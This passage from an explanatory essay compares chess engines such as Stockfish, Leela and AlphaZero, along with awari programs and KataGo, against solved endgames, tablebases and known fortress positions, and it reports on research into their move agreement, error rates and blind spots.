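Strong players regard both replies as sound, so the preference is probably a harmless quirk. AlphaZero's training method may help reinforce such preferences. The network learns to predict the moves that the search selects, and the search mostly explores moves the network already rates highly. A small early lead for one of two equally good moves could therefore grow with training. More training would then make each run more consistent in its choice without making different runs more likely to agree.

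### Positions from ordinary human games

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested engines on a very different kind of position, taken from games on the chess website Lichess. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine groups, from 1100 to 1900. After removing the opening moves and moves made in a rush, they had about 500,000 positions per group. They compared Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15 with several Leela networks, from a near-beginner to a very strong one.

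As Leela became stronger, its agreement with Stockfish at depth 15 rose from 23 to 47 percent. But its agreement with Stockfish at depth 1, which looks only one move ahead and plays far worse, rose by exactly the same amount. Most of the increase must therefore come from Leela learning to avoid senseless moves, not from two strong players approaching perfect play.

Searching deeper did not bring Stockfish closer to Leela, either. Its agreement with the strongest Leela network was 47 percent at depth 1, 41 percent at depth 5 and 47 percent at depth 15. Laskos found that Stockfish did approach Leela with more computation, but he used longer searches and chose positions that make engines disagree. The effect may appear only once Stockfish is already searching deeply, or it may be weaker in positions from ordinary games.

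The study's main purpose was to predict human moves. Stockfish matched them between 33 and 41 percent of the time, depending on its depth and on the players' ratings. Depths 11, 13 and 15 gave almost identical results, despite considerable differences in playing strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues concluded that the way Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to the way humans do.

Stronger human players chose the same move as Stockfish slightly more often. At depth 15, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. Leela's strongest network matched human moves more often than any version of Stockfish, up to 46 percent of the time, but its rate too was nearly the same for weak and strong players.

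To predict human moves better, the researchers built Maia, a set of networks with the same basic design as Leela's that learned from human games instead of self-play. Maia matched 46 to 53 percent of human moves. The Maia network trained on players rated around 1900 agreed with the strongest Leela network on 63 percent of moves, while Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with that Leela network on only 47 percent. Stockfish plays far better than a 1900-rated human, so strength cannot explain why Maia agreed with Leela more often. The shared network design is the obvious candidate, although Maia may also have learned from human games the natural-looking moves that Leela tends to choose.

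One finding does fit the idea that good players agree when one move is clearly best. The larger the gap between Stockfish's evaluations of the best and second-best moves, the more often both Leela and Maia predicted the human's move. Part of this effect is trivial, because when a position has only one good move, that move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

### A new Stockfish and a change of opening

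In September 2020, Stockfish 12 replaced much of the engine's handwritten evaluation with NNUE, the small neural network described earlier. Laskos compared Stockfish 12 with Leela that month in *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, giving each engine half a second per move. The positions came from grandmaster openings, three moves into the game.

Stockfish 11 agreed with Leela on 53 percent of moves, and Stockfish 12 agreed with Leela on 64 percent. Stockfish 12 agreed with Stockfish 11 on only 53 percent, so it was closer to Leela than to its own predecessor. Stockfish had not yet begun to use networks trained on Leela's data, so direct copying of Leela's judgments cannot explain the result.

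Laskos repeated the test in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Leela had never trained on those positions, and agreement was much lower. Stockfish 11 matched Leela on 45 percent of moves and Stockfish 12 on 43 percent, so the large gain between versions had disappeared.

Shared preferences in familiar openings are a more plausible explanation for Stockfish 12's increased agreement with Leela than better play alone. If better play were the only cause, some of the increase should have carried over to Chess960, where the same skills apply and the rules are the same apart from castling. Leela certainly had strong preferences in standard openings. Half a second of search left its policy's first choice unchanged 80 percent of the time there, compared with 47 percent in Chess960. Laskos likened this to an opening book, a stored list of moves that an engine can play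 without searching.

The shared preferences could still be good ones. Standard openings are the most thoroughly studied positions in chess, and two strong engines might agree there because both have found the best moves. Agreement would then fall in Chess960 because the engines find the best moves less often in unfamiliar positions. Laskos's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that agreement on familiar positions may not predict agreement on unfamiliar ones well.

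### Shared training data since 2021

On 14 June 2021, Stockfish adopted an evaluation network trained on data from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's *The importance of open data* (2021) describes this as the first concrete result of an agreement between the two projects to share data and tools. Leela's self-play had produced an enormous number of evaluated positions, which the project had released under an open license.

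Training adjusts a network until its scores are close to the target scores for many positions. When the targets come from Leela, Stockfish's network learns to reproduce Leela's scores, including the wrong ones. Search can correct some of these errors during a game, but any that remain will lead both engines to the same bad move. Closer agreement between the two engines since 2021 could therefore come as easily from training Stockfish on Leela's scores as from both engines getting closer to ideal play.

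Stockfish has continued to depend on this data. In the release notes for version 17, the Stockfish team called Leela's data essential for training its networks. For version 18, released in January 2026, the team rebuilt its training system, partly so it could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

Even with Leela's evaluations in its training data, Stockfish still played more like its own earlier versions than like Leela. FireFather's list, which extends to Stockfish 15 (released in 2022), gives the closest match for each engine. Stockfish 15 chose the same move as Stockfish 14.1 on 64 percent of moves. Leela's closest match was Fat Fritz, at 56 percent, so no version of Stockfish on the list can have matched Leela more often than that.

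Published comparisons seem to stop there, and none appears to cover the Stockfish and Leela versions of 2025 and 2026, perhaps partly because testers lost confidence in comparing moves. rebel13.nl's *NNUE Research Project* (2021) treats it as common knowledge that this method does not work for NNUE networks, and compares their scores instead. It calculates the root-mean-square difference between two engines' scores across positions, so a lower number means more similar evaluations. By this measure, Fat Fritz 2, a commercial rival that also uses NNUE, was closer to Stockfish 13 (51) than Stockfish 12 was (60).

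Some newer engines would allow a cleaner test. A 2025 presentation from the chess training site Killer Chess Training lists Obsidian as trained on Leela's data, and Berserk and PlentyChess as trained on their own. The site's initial impression is that PlentyChess evaluates positions very differently from Stockfish and Obsidian. Apart from Leela, all these engines use alpha-beta search with an NNUE network, so a tester could give them equal time and measure how often each chooses the same move as Leela. If Obsidian matched Leela much more often than equally strong engines trained on their own data, the shared data would be the likely cause. If they all matched Leela about equally often, and more often the longer they searched, the case for convergence would be much stronger than it was in 2019.

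## Chess engines compared with solved endgames and solved games

In small endgames, a tablebase can show whether a move is good, while agreement between two engines does not. Researchers who test engines against tablebases usually count a move as a mistake only if it worsens the result under perfect play, so they do not penalize harmless quirks.

Textbooks are a poorer standard, because an engine that departs from the book may still be playing correctly. Brito Neto, Silva Filho and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating Deep Learning-based Chess-Engine Endgame Strategies*, where they had Leela and Stockfish play 19 endgames from chess books. Leela matched 81 of the books' 200 moves and Stockfish matched 45.

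### How a tablebase is built and used

Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which is backward induction applied to every legal position with a given set of pieces. The program marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move, then goes through the positions repeatedly, marking those whose result follows from the ones already marked. When a pass marks nothing new, the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting endgames first. To save space, positions that are mirror images can share an entry. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free set covering seven pieces.

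A program looks up a position by converting it to an index number and reading the result stored under that number. Looking up the position after each legal move shows which moves win, draw or lose. Engines can do this during a game, and Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* lists a setting for tables of up to seven pieces. The tests described here measure how well engines play small endgames without these tables.

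### Leela in endgames with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on all the nontrivial endgames with three and four pieces, counting the kings. They kept only positions where the legal moves lead to at least two different results, since an engine cannot make a mistake in the others. Leela chose one move in each position.

The two networks came from the same training run. The strong one had a self-play rating of 3062, and the weak one, from soon after training began, was rated 1717. The weak network was also somewhat smaller, so extra training may not explain the whole difference between them. Each network first played without search, choosing the move its policy rated highest, and then played with a search of 400 simulations. A simulation is one pass down the search tree and back.

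The table shows the number of mistakes in the four-piece endgames. The figures for 1,600 simulations come from Haque (2021), the master's thesis on the same experiments.

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
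| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

In endgames with a pawn on each side, the weak network made a mistake in about one position in ten without search, and the strong network in one in 227. With a search of 400 simulations, the strong network's rate fell to one in about 11,000. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with search.

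Across all six four-piece endgames, the strong network made 714 mistakes with 400 simulations, 249 with 800 and 89 with 1,600. Each doubling of the search removed almost two-thirds of the remaining mistakes. At 1,600 simulations, Leela made a mistake in about one of every 230,000 positions. This is strong evidence that departures from ideal play become rare as an engine improves, at least in endgames this small.

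Leela might still fail to win some of the positions it got right, because it made only one move in each, and that move did not have to make progress toward a win. Haque left for future work the question of how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule. The error rates also cover all legal positions, including many that would hardly ever arise in a game.

Leela did much worse with five pieces. Haque tested a random sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network erred in 1.9 percent of them without search and 0.028 percent with 1,600 simulations. The error rate with search was about 65 times the average for the four-piece endgames. Haque chose this endgame partly because it contains difficult positions, so the extra piece may not explain the whole increase. Still, we can infer little from near-perfect play with four pieces about how close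 Leela comes to perfection with all thirty-two.

### Why some mistakes remain

Without search, the strong network made mistakes most often in unusual kinds of position. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by "decision depth". For a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. The network erred more often at depths with few positions, even when the win was short. For example, drawn positions with queen against rook are rare, and the network misplayed 2 percent of them.

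The obvious explanation, that Leela's training games included few such positions, remains a conjecture. Haque and colleagues counted how common the positions were in the tablebase but did not check the training games, and positions that are rare in a tablebase can be common in play.

Search removed the link between rarity and mistakes. With 400 simulations, all of Leela's remaining mistakes with queen against rook were at high decision depths. Even a small search can find a short win that the network has never learned, but it may not reach the end of a long one.

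Some mistakes survive longer searches because the network's value estimates are wrong. As Leela visits a move more often, its search depends less on the policy and more on the average value of the positions that follow the move. If the network misjudges many of those positions, the search may keep favoring the wrong move even with more simulations.

In one of Haque's examples, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by moving the pawn to d4. In the main line, both pawns become queens, and White then gives three checks in a row, the last of which wins the black queen. Leela's policy slightly favored the pawn move, but the network valued it at only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. It valued a king move that leads only to a draw at 0.15. Leela therefore played the king move in searches of up to 1,600 simulations. After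 about 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions in which the black queen was lost, and the network valued these at over 0.99. From 2,700 simulations on, Leela played the winning move.

Other positions took Leela many more simulations. In one, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and is in check from a rook on b4 protected by the black king on a5. Moving the white king to d3 or d5 wins, but Leela chose c3, which draws, until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In a five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to drawing moves and did not settle on a winning move until after 80,187 simulations. That is about a hundred times the 800 simulations per move it used in its training games.

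A long solution does not always make a position hard for an engine. The longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 half-moves, and Leela's policy chose a winning first move in that position without search. Adding search did not change the move.

More search eventually corrected Leela's errors in the examples that Haque and colleagues studied, and a tournament game would allow far more than 1,600 simulations per move. But an observer who knew which positions Leela misvalued could predict its mistakes at a given number of simulations. Leela was therefore not efficient relative to that observer, even though its error rate was tiny.

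### Stockfish and Leela in the same endgames

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Stockfish 15.1 and a newer version of Leela on the same endgames with three to five pieces. For five pieces, they used a random sample of 1 percent of positions. They first tested the engines without search, using what they called each engine's raw policy.

The engines made their mistakes in different endgames. With three pieces, Stockfish made 19 mistakes and Leela made 196. With four pieces, Leela made fewer mistakes overall, about 87,000 to Stockfish's 147,000. Its advantage was proportionally largest in won positions with rook against rook, where Stockfish made 12,759 mistakes and Leela made 1,839. But in won positions with queen against bishop, Stockfish made fewer, 787 to Leela's 2,638.

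In the five-piece endgames, Black had a king and a pawn, and White had a king and two stronger pieces. Stockfish made fewer mistakes than Leela in five of the six endgames. It did best with queen and rook against pawn, where it made about 2,600 mistakes and Leela made about 11,700. Leela did better with bishop and knight, the hardest combination for both engines.

Sadmine and colleagues expected few mistakes in positions where White was attacking the black pawn, because human players rarely miss the chance to capture the last pawn. With queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 57.5 percent of the won positions that Stockfish played correctly, but in 87 percent of those it misplayed. By these figures, Stockfish was about five times as likely to err when the pawn was under attack. Leela had no such weakness, and Stockfish showed none nearly as strong in any other endgame.

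This looks like a narrow weakness in an endgame that Stockfish otherwise played well. It misplayed only 0.26 percent of the won positions, its lowest error rate in won five-piece positions. The cause is unclear because the paper does not report which moves Stockfish chose instead.

Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 nodes in four groups of positions where Leela had done much better. Both made far fewer mistakes and the gap narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead. But Leela uses much more computation per node, so the same node limit does not give the engines equal computation. In an example from Stockfish's documentation, the engine uses 609 nodes to search only five half-moves deep from the starting position. A fairer comparison would give each engine the same time on hardware that suits it.

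### Did the researchers weaken Stockfish?

Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish's rating option then allowed, to make them similar in strength. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this option makes the engine play worse on purpose. Stockfish converts the rating into a skill level, finds at least four candidate moves and adds a random bonus to the scores of the weaker ones, which sometimes makes it choose a worse move. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) records the change that introduced the conversion, so the option already worked this way when Stockfish 15.1 came out.

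The rating has no effect unless the user also turns on a separate strength limit, which is off by default. The paper does not mention whether the researchers turned it on. If they did, the limit may have caused some of Stockfish's mistakes, though its effect should have been small at the top of the range. If they didn't, the rating setting did nothing to match the engines' strength. Stockfish's developers also warn that ratings based on different reference opponents are not comparable, so equal ratings would not guarantee equal strength.

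Another problem with the test without search is that Stockfish probably looked at least one move ahead, while Leela did not look ahead at all. Leela's network produces a policy, which can be used to choose a move directly, but Stockfish's network only scores positions, so Stockfish has to score the positions that its moves lead to. The paper does not explain how Stockfish chose its moves.

Deliberate mistakes would make Stockfish look worse than it is, and looking ahead would make it look better than a network without search. Because the totals may be biased in both directions, they do not show which engine is closer to perfect play. The differences between endgames are more informative. Stockfish did much better in some endgames and much worse in others, even though the settings were the same throughout. A random bonus also does not readily explain why attacked pawns were such a problem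 in only one endgame. The results therefore suggest that the two designs lead to different weaknesses, at least with little or no search.

Nobody seems to have published similar counts for the Stockfish and Leela versions of 2025 and 2026. Leela has since moved to transformers, so its current networks may have different weaknesses.

### Champion programs in the game of awari

Chess tablebases cover only endgames, but some simpler games have complete solutions. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, used retrograde analysis to solve awari, an old African game. Two players with six pits each take turns moving stones around the board, and whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins. A computer with 144 processors analyzed 889 billion positions in 51 hours and found that perfect play leads to a draw.

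Romein and Bal then checked eight games from the 2000 Computer Olympiad between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level. Marvin chose a correct move 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent, although observers had expected nearly optimal play. Some mistakes came from the programs' opening books, as early as the third move. Both programs had exact databases for positions with up to 34 stones, so all their mistakes came earlier in the game.

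These percentages are not comparable with the chess results, because Romein and Bal counted any move that gave up a stone as wrong, even if it didn't change who won. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a study of programs that learn by self-play, also used a strict standard for Connect Four, with a solver that distinguishes between moves that lead to the same result.

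Most of the awari mistakes were small. The programs lost about a quarter of a stone per move on average, and Romein and Bal estimated that either would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. Marvin won the match 4.5–3.5 although it chose correct moves less often than Softwari, and it won the final game with 13 wrong moves. Eight games are too few to rank the programs, but they show that a champion can play far from perfectly without anyone noticing until the game is solved.

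### KataGo in solved Go endgames

In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory. The board fills up during play, so researchers cannot build endgame databases like those for chess. But they can solve some endgames in which the remaining contested areas are independent. A solver analyzes each area separately and then works out the best order of play.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, whose design is based on AlphaZero's. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 percent of them without search and in 74 percent with a search of 100 visits. As the researchers increased the search to 102,400 visits, its success rate rose and then fell. In the small chess endgames, by contrast, total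 mistakes kept falling with each increase in search.

KataGo did much better in easier positions taken from perfect play of some of these problems. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo won 109 of 120 games against the solver from winning positions. The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side.

Some of KataGo's departures from the solver's choices did not affect the result. The solver can rank moves by their incentive, which is how much they improve the local area. In 345 positions derived from one problem, KataGo's strong network always chose a move that kept the best result, but it chose a move with the highest incentive only 73 percent of the time. A search of 100 visits raised this to 74 percent.

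Other departures from perfect play cost KataGo the game. Husna and Müller found that it often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. In one of the original problems, only one move wins, and KataGo did not find it even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at less than 40 percent whichever move White chose, and after 25,600 visits it was devoting almost all its search to a losing move.

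## Positions that strong chess engines misjudge

Endgame tablebases give the true result of positions with up to seven pieces. With more pieces, the result can't be looked up, but in some positions a person can work it out by a short argument that strong engines miss. The best-known kind is the fortress, in which the side with less material can draw because the opponent cannot break through its defense, sometimes even with an extra queen.

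### Why engines miss fortresses

Suppose White is a queen ahead but can't break through Black's fortress, and an engine looks 30 half-moves ahead. White can shuffle its pieces in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of these lines end with White still a queen ahead. The evaluation function rewards extra material and active pieces, so it scores the final positions as good for White, and minimax carries that score back to the current position. The fifty-move rule would eventually make the game a draw, but only after 100 half-moves, and a pawn move restarts the count. The engine can therefore search much deeper and still report about the same advantage. A human who sees that White has no way in can recognize the draw without examining each line.

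McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes a game from April 2025 in which this happened to Stockfish. Playing White against Leela, it had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, it was attacking on the kingside, and it was about to win another pawn. Stockfish scored the position as an almost certain win. The game continued as follows:

1. On move 47, Leela captured on f5 with its queen, and a white pawn took the queen.
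2. Over the next three moves, Leela put its bishop on f6, its king on f8 and a rook on e7. White's queen and rooks now had no square through which they could enter Black's position.
3. For 32 moves, both sides rearranged their pieces. Stockfish brought its rooks to e1 and e4 and its queen to f3, while Leela moved its king to d8 and its knight to f8.
4. On move 83, Stockfish made the only real attempt to break through, capturing on e5 with a rook. Black's rook recaptured, White's other rook took that one, and Black's bishop took the last rook.
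5. Stockfish pushed its f-pawn to f7 and brought its queen to f5 and then e4. Leela's bishop dropped back to g7 and returned to e5, and the queen still had no way in.

The game was drawn after 132 moves. Leela had predicted the fortress and Stockfish had not, yet Stockfish won the match. We can't tell from the game whether the misjudgment hurt Stockfish's result. It did only if Stockfish had passed up a winning move earlier, and McShane does not say whether it had.

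### When a wrong evaluation leads to a wrong move

In 2017, the physicist Roger Penrose published a position that engines misjudged even more badly. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping its king on light squares, where the bishops cannot attack it.

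Engines scored the position as winning for Black. Devangshu Datta, writing in Business Standard that year, pointed out that an engine defending the white side would still find the right moves and draw, while reporting that it was losing. He thought the same was true of fortresses that arise in ordinary games. This can happen because an engine chooses moves by comparing their scores. If every score is too low by about the same amount, the best move still scores highest, and the engine makes no mistake by the tablebase standard.

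In Penrose's position, White can draw only by moving its king to a neighboring light square. Any other move loses. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave the position to a version of AlphaZero that had received relatively little training. Its policy rated all the legal moves as equally likely, and after searching, it predicted a loss whichever one it chose, so it had little basis for preferring a drawing move to a losing one.

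Wrong evaluations do the most damage when a player can still choose whether to enter a locked position or how to leave one. McShane cites a 1970 game between two humans in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took it at once and faced a fortress, although analysis shows that he could have won by delaying the capture. Copeland writes in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* (c. 2021) that engines also take the queen.

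Copeland also describes a three-minute game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka. Nakamura locked the position and then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka's rooks had nowhere to go, but it still evaluated its position as winning. As the fifty-move limit approached, it sacrificed a pawn to avoid the draw, a mistake that lost the game. An engine with an accurate evaluation would have accepted the draw.

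### Plaskett's Puzzle

Engines overrate the side with more material in fortresses. In Plaskett's Puzzle, which is not a fortress, the side that seems to be losing can force checkmate. Gijs van Breukelen composed the puzzle in 1970, and it became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

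In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish 14 and Leela a corrected version of the puzzle, in which White moves first and can force mate in 15. White starts with a knight check on f6. Two moves later, it leaves the knight open to capture so that its bishop can give check.

Stockfish found the mate after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, having searched nearly 1.9 billion positions. It probably took this long because it searches unpromising moves less deeply. The bishop check loses a knight, so Stockfish would have placed it near the end of its list of moves and cut short the lines that follow it. But each new pass of the search goes deeper than the last, which extends these shortened lines too. Stockfish found the mate, which is about 30 half-moves long, at a nominal depth of 37.

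Leela searched 60 million nodes without finding the mate. Its policy gave the winning check a probability of 7.4 percent and a tempting knight capture 15.8 percent. The search widened this difference, spending 92.5 percent of its nodes on the capture and 7.4 percent on the check. The positions after the check look lost until the search reaches the mate, so their early evaluations gave the search no reason to spend more nodes there.

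Stockfish is built for ordinary processors and Leela for graphics chips, so Maharaj and colleagues treated the engines' speeds in a TCEC event as a fair basis for comparison. This made one Leela node equivalent to about 1,084 Stockfish nodes. By that measure, Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish and still failed.

But once the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Leela had already spent about 4.4 million nodes on that move in its original search, so it may not have been far from the solution. It mostly had trouble choosing which first move to examine. The puzzle shows how a weakness can follow from a search method, though a single puzzle can't establish which engine is better at puzzles in general.

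### Different scores for equivalent positions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a way to catch wrong evaluations without knowing the right ones. They gave engines pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the scores differ widely, at least one of them is wrong. They used four checks:

- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
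- **Board transformations:** in a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.
- **Position mirroring:** giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White should leave the score the same for the player to move.
- **Recommended moves:** the score should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it considers best.

The researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games and generated 200,000 random eight-piece positions for the board transformations. They scored each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Leela searched 400 nodes per position.

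They also tested Stockfish 15.1 with NNUE and with the older handwritten evaluation. They adjusted the number of nodes each version searched until it scored about 50 percent in matches against Leela. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with NNUE and about 4.1 million with the handwritten evaluation. The table shows how often the scores of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale. The last column is for a weaker engine, the handwritten version limited to 81,000 nodes.

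| Check | Leela, 400 nodes | NNUE, 81,000 | Handwritten, 4.1 million | Handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 0.09% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Recommended moves | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Forced moves | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Position mirroring | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

At equal strength, Stockfish gave contradictory scores two to five times as often with NNUE as with the handwritten evaluation. So engines that win equally often can still differ considerably in how often they make this kind of error. The handwritten version's extra search seems to be the reason. With only 81,000 nodes, it did no better than NNUE on any of the four checks and much worse on board transformations. Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that more search improves consistency more than a better evaluation function does.

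Leela's much lower figures do not prove that it is more consistent than Stockfish. Stockfish reports a 100 percent chance of winning when it rates a win as likely enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This pushes Stockfish's scores toward the ends of the scale and exaggerates the differences among those scores.

Some of Leela's contradictions led to bad moves. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because White could now force checkmate.

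More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the number of contradictions on the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a contradiction. Each doubling of the search removed roughly a third to a half of the contradictions. It removed a larger share of Leela's mistakes in four-piece endgames.

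Random sampling may also understate the problem. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined positions and kept those that Leela scored most inconsistently. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, its scores differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05 percent of random positions and in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the algorithm's positions. An opponent looking for weaknesses can find more than ordinary play would reveal, as later work on Go also showed.

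These engines searched only briefly, however. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 would search 81,000 nodes in less than a thousandth of a second. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study that had found similar contradictions in Stockfish at a search depth of ten half-moves. The contradictions reappeared under the original conditions, but Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every position had some depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared. Martin and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

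The checks also miss errors that an engine makes consistently. An engine that scores a fortress as a win will probably score the mirror-image position as a win too, and so pass the check. Deeper search can remove contradictions without making the engine better at recognizing fortresses.

### Which blind spots have shrunk

Zahavy and colleagues assembled 53 fortresses, blocked positions and variations on Penrose's ideas, and tested whether programs could tell if each was a win, a draw or a loss. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 judged 32 percent correctly and Stockfish 15 judged 57 percent correctly. Nothing in the study suggests that Stockfish's developers had targeted these positions, so general progress is the most likely cause. Increasing the time from 2 minutes to 20 raised Stockfish 15's score from 42 to 57 percent, but raised Stockfish 8's by only two percentage points.

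The researchers chose these positions because they were hard for computers, so we can't treat 43 percent as Stockfish 15's error rate on all positions, or even on all fortresses. The test also scored evaluations, not moves. Chosen examples can show that a blind spot exists and can be used to compare versions of an engine, but estimating an error rate would require a random sample of positions from real games and the true result of each.

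Even a collection of an engine's own failures can give a misleading impression. Zahavy and colleagues also selected 560 difficult puzzles that Stockfish 15 could not solve with a very short search. When they gave it 20 minutes per move, it solved over 99 percent of them. (The puzzles' official solutions had themselves come from Stockfish analysis, which made this test easier for it.)

The version of AlphaZero with less training evaluated only about 4 percent of the 53 positions correctly. The researchers then let it start half of its training games from difficult positions, including these 53, without telling it the answers, and it learned to evaluate 96 percent of them correctly. It had failed earlier because normal self-play had not included such positions, not because its network or search method made the problem unsolvable.

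However, training AlphaZero on one kind of locked position taught it little about another. When the researchers trained it on a random 36 of the positions, it got 88 percent of the other 17 right. When they instead held back Penrose's original position and all its variations and trained it on the remaining 36, it got only 12 percent of the held-back positions right.

Blind spots can also vary between agents that share an algorithm. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten AlphaZero players and rewarded nine of them for playing differently from the others. The player trained only to win solved 68 percent of 200 hard puzzles, while 84 percent were solved by at least one of the ten. Ten players can solve more puzzles than one even without being trained to differ, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

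Since then, networks have become better at recognizing at least some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a position in which a transformer network finds the only drawing move, a king move, and correctly evaluates the resulting fortress as a draw. Transformers connect distant squares more easily than Leela's older networks did, which may help because judging a fortress requires considering the whole board. If so, the improvement would be general, but a single position is weak evidence of that.

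The Stockfish team reported that version 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than before. It attributed the improvement to Correction History and other refinements to the search. Correction History is not specific to fortresses, but it should help with them because the same locked structure appears throughout the search. The team did not specify the other refinements, so some may have been aimed at fortresses directly. It also gave no separate figures for fortresses, so it is unclear how much better fortress evaluation contributed to the overall gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17.

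The Stockfish 19 announcement describes a targeted repair of a flaw that came from the engine's own design, though it does not mention fortresses. Since version 16.1, Stockfish had used a second, smaller network alongside its main one. The developers removed the smaller network, which made the engine stronger in positions where that network had performed poorly.

In early 2026, users were still finding positions that leading engines had trouble evaluating. In January, Ajedrecista (2026) asked a computer chess forum, in *Fortress here?*, about a position from a fast online game. White had a rook and a bishop against a queen, and Black seemed unable to make progress. Reckless, the runner-up in the latest TCEC season, put Black ahead by 3.54 pawns after seven seconds. A development version of Stockfish scored the position as almost exactly equal, but only after 37 minutes and 22 billion nodes.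 The engines had very different amounts of time, so this is not a fair comparison, and nobody in the thread proved that the position was a draw.

Stockfish 18 came out on 31 January, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. In March, a poster in the forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Corbit, 2026) tested a composed endgame in which White can draw. Leela and a newer development version of Stockfish both found the correct first move at once. But Leela did not score the position as a draw until its main line reached White's tenth move, and Stockfish did not until the eighth. Crystal 9, a Stockfish derivative, scored the position as equal, then put Black three pawns ahead, then scored it as equal again. As in Penrose's position, the engines could choose the right move while misjudging the result.

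Corbit was experimenting with a more targeted repair. His code counts how long a line of play has gone on without either side's evaluation improving. After long enough, the engine applies one of its shortcuts for skipping moves more cautiously. He did not report whether the change makes the engine stronger or weaker overall.

Tools for detecting fortresses have existed for much longer. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) described a partly automatic method that works with any strong chess program, but did not consider whether building it into one would be practical. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argued that fortress detection has not been worth the added complexity. The commenter thought a version of Stockfish that fixed the problem would be fairly easy to make but slightly weaker overall. If that is right, developers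 who keep only the changes that win more games have a reason to leave the problem unfixed.

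## Go programs beaten by opponents trained to find their weaknesses

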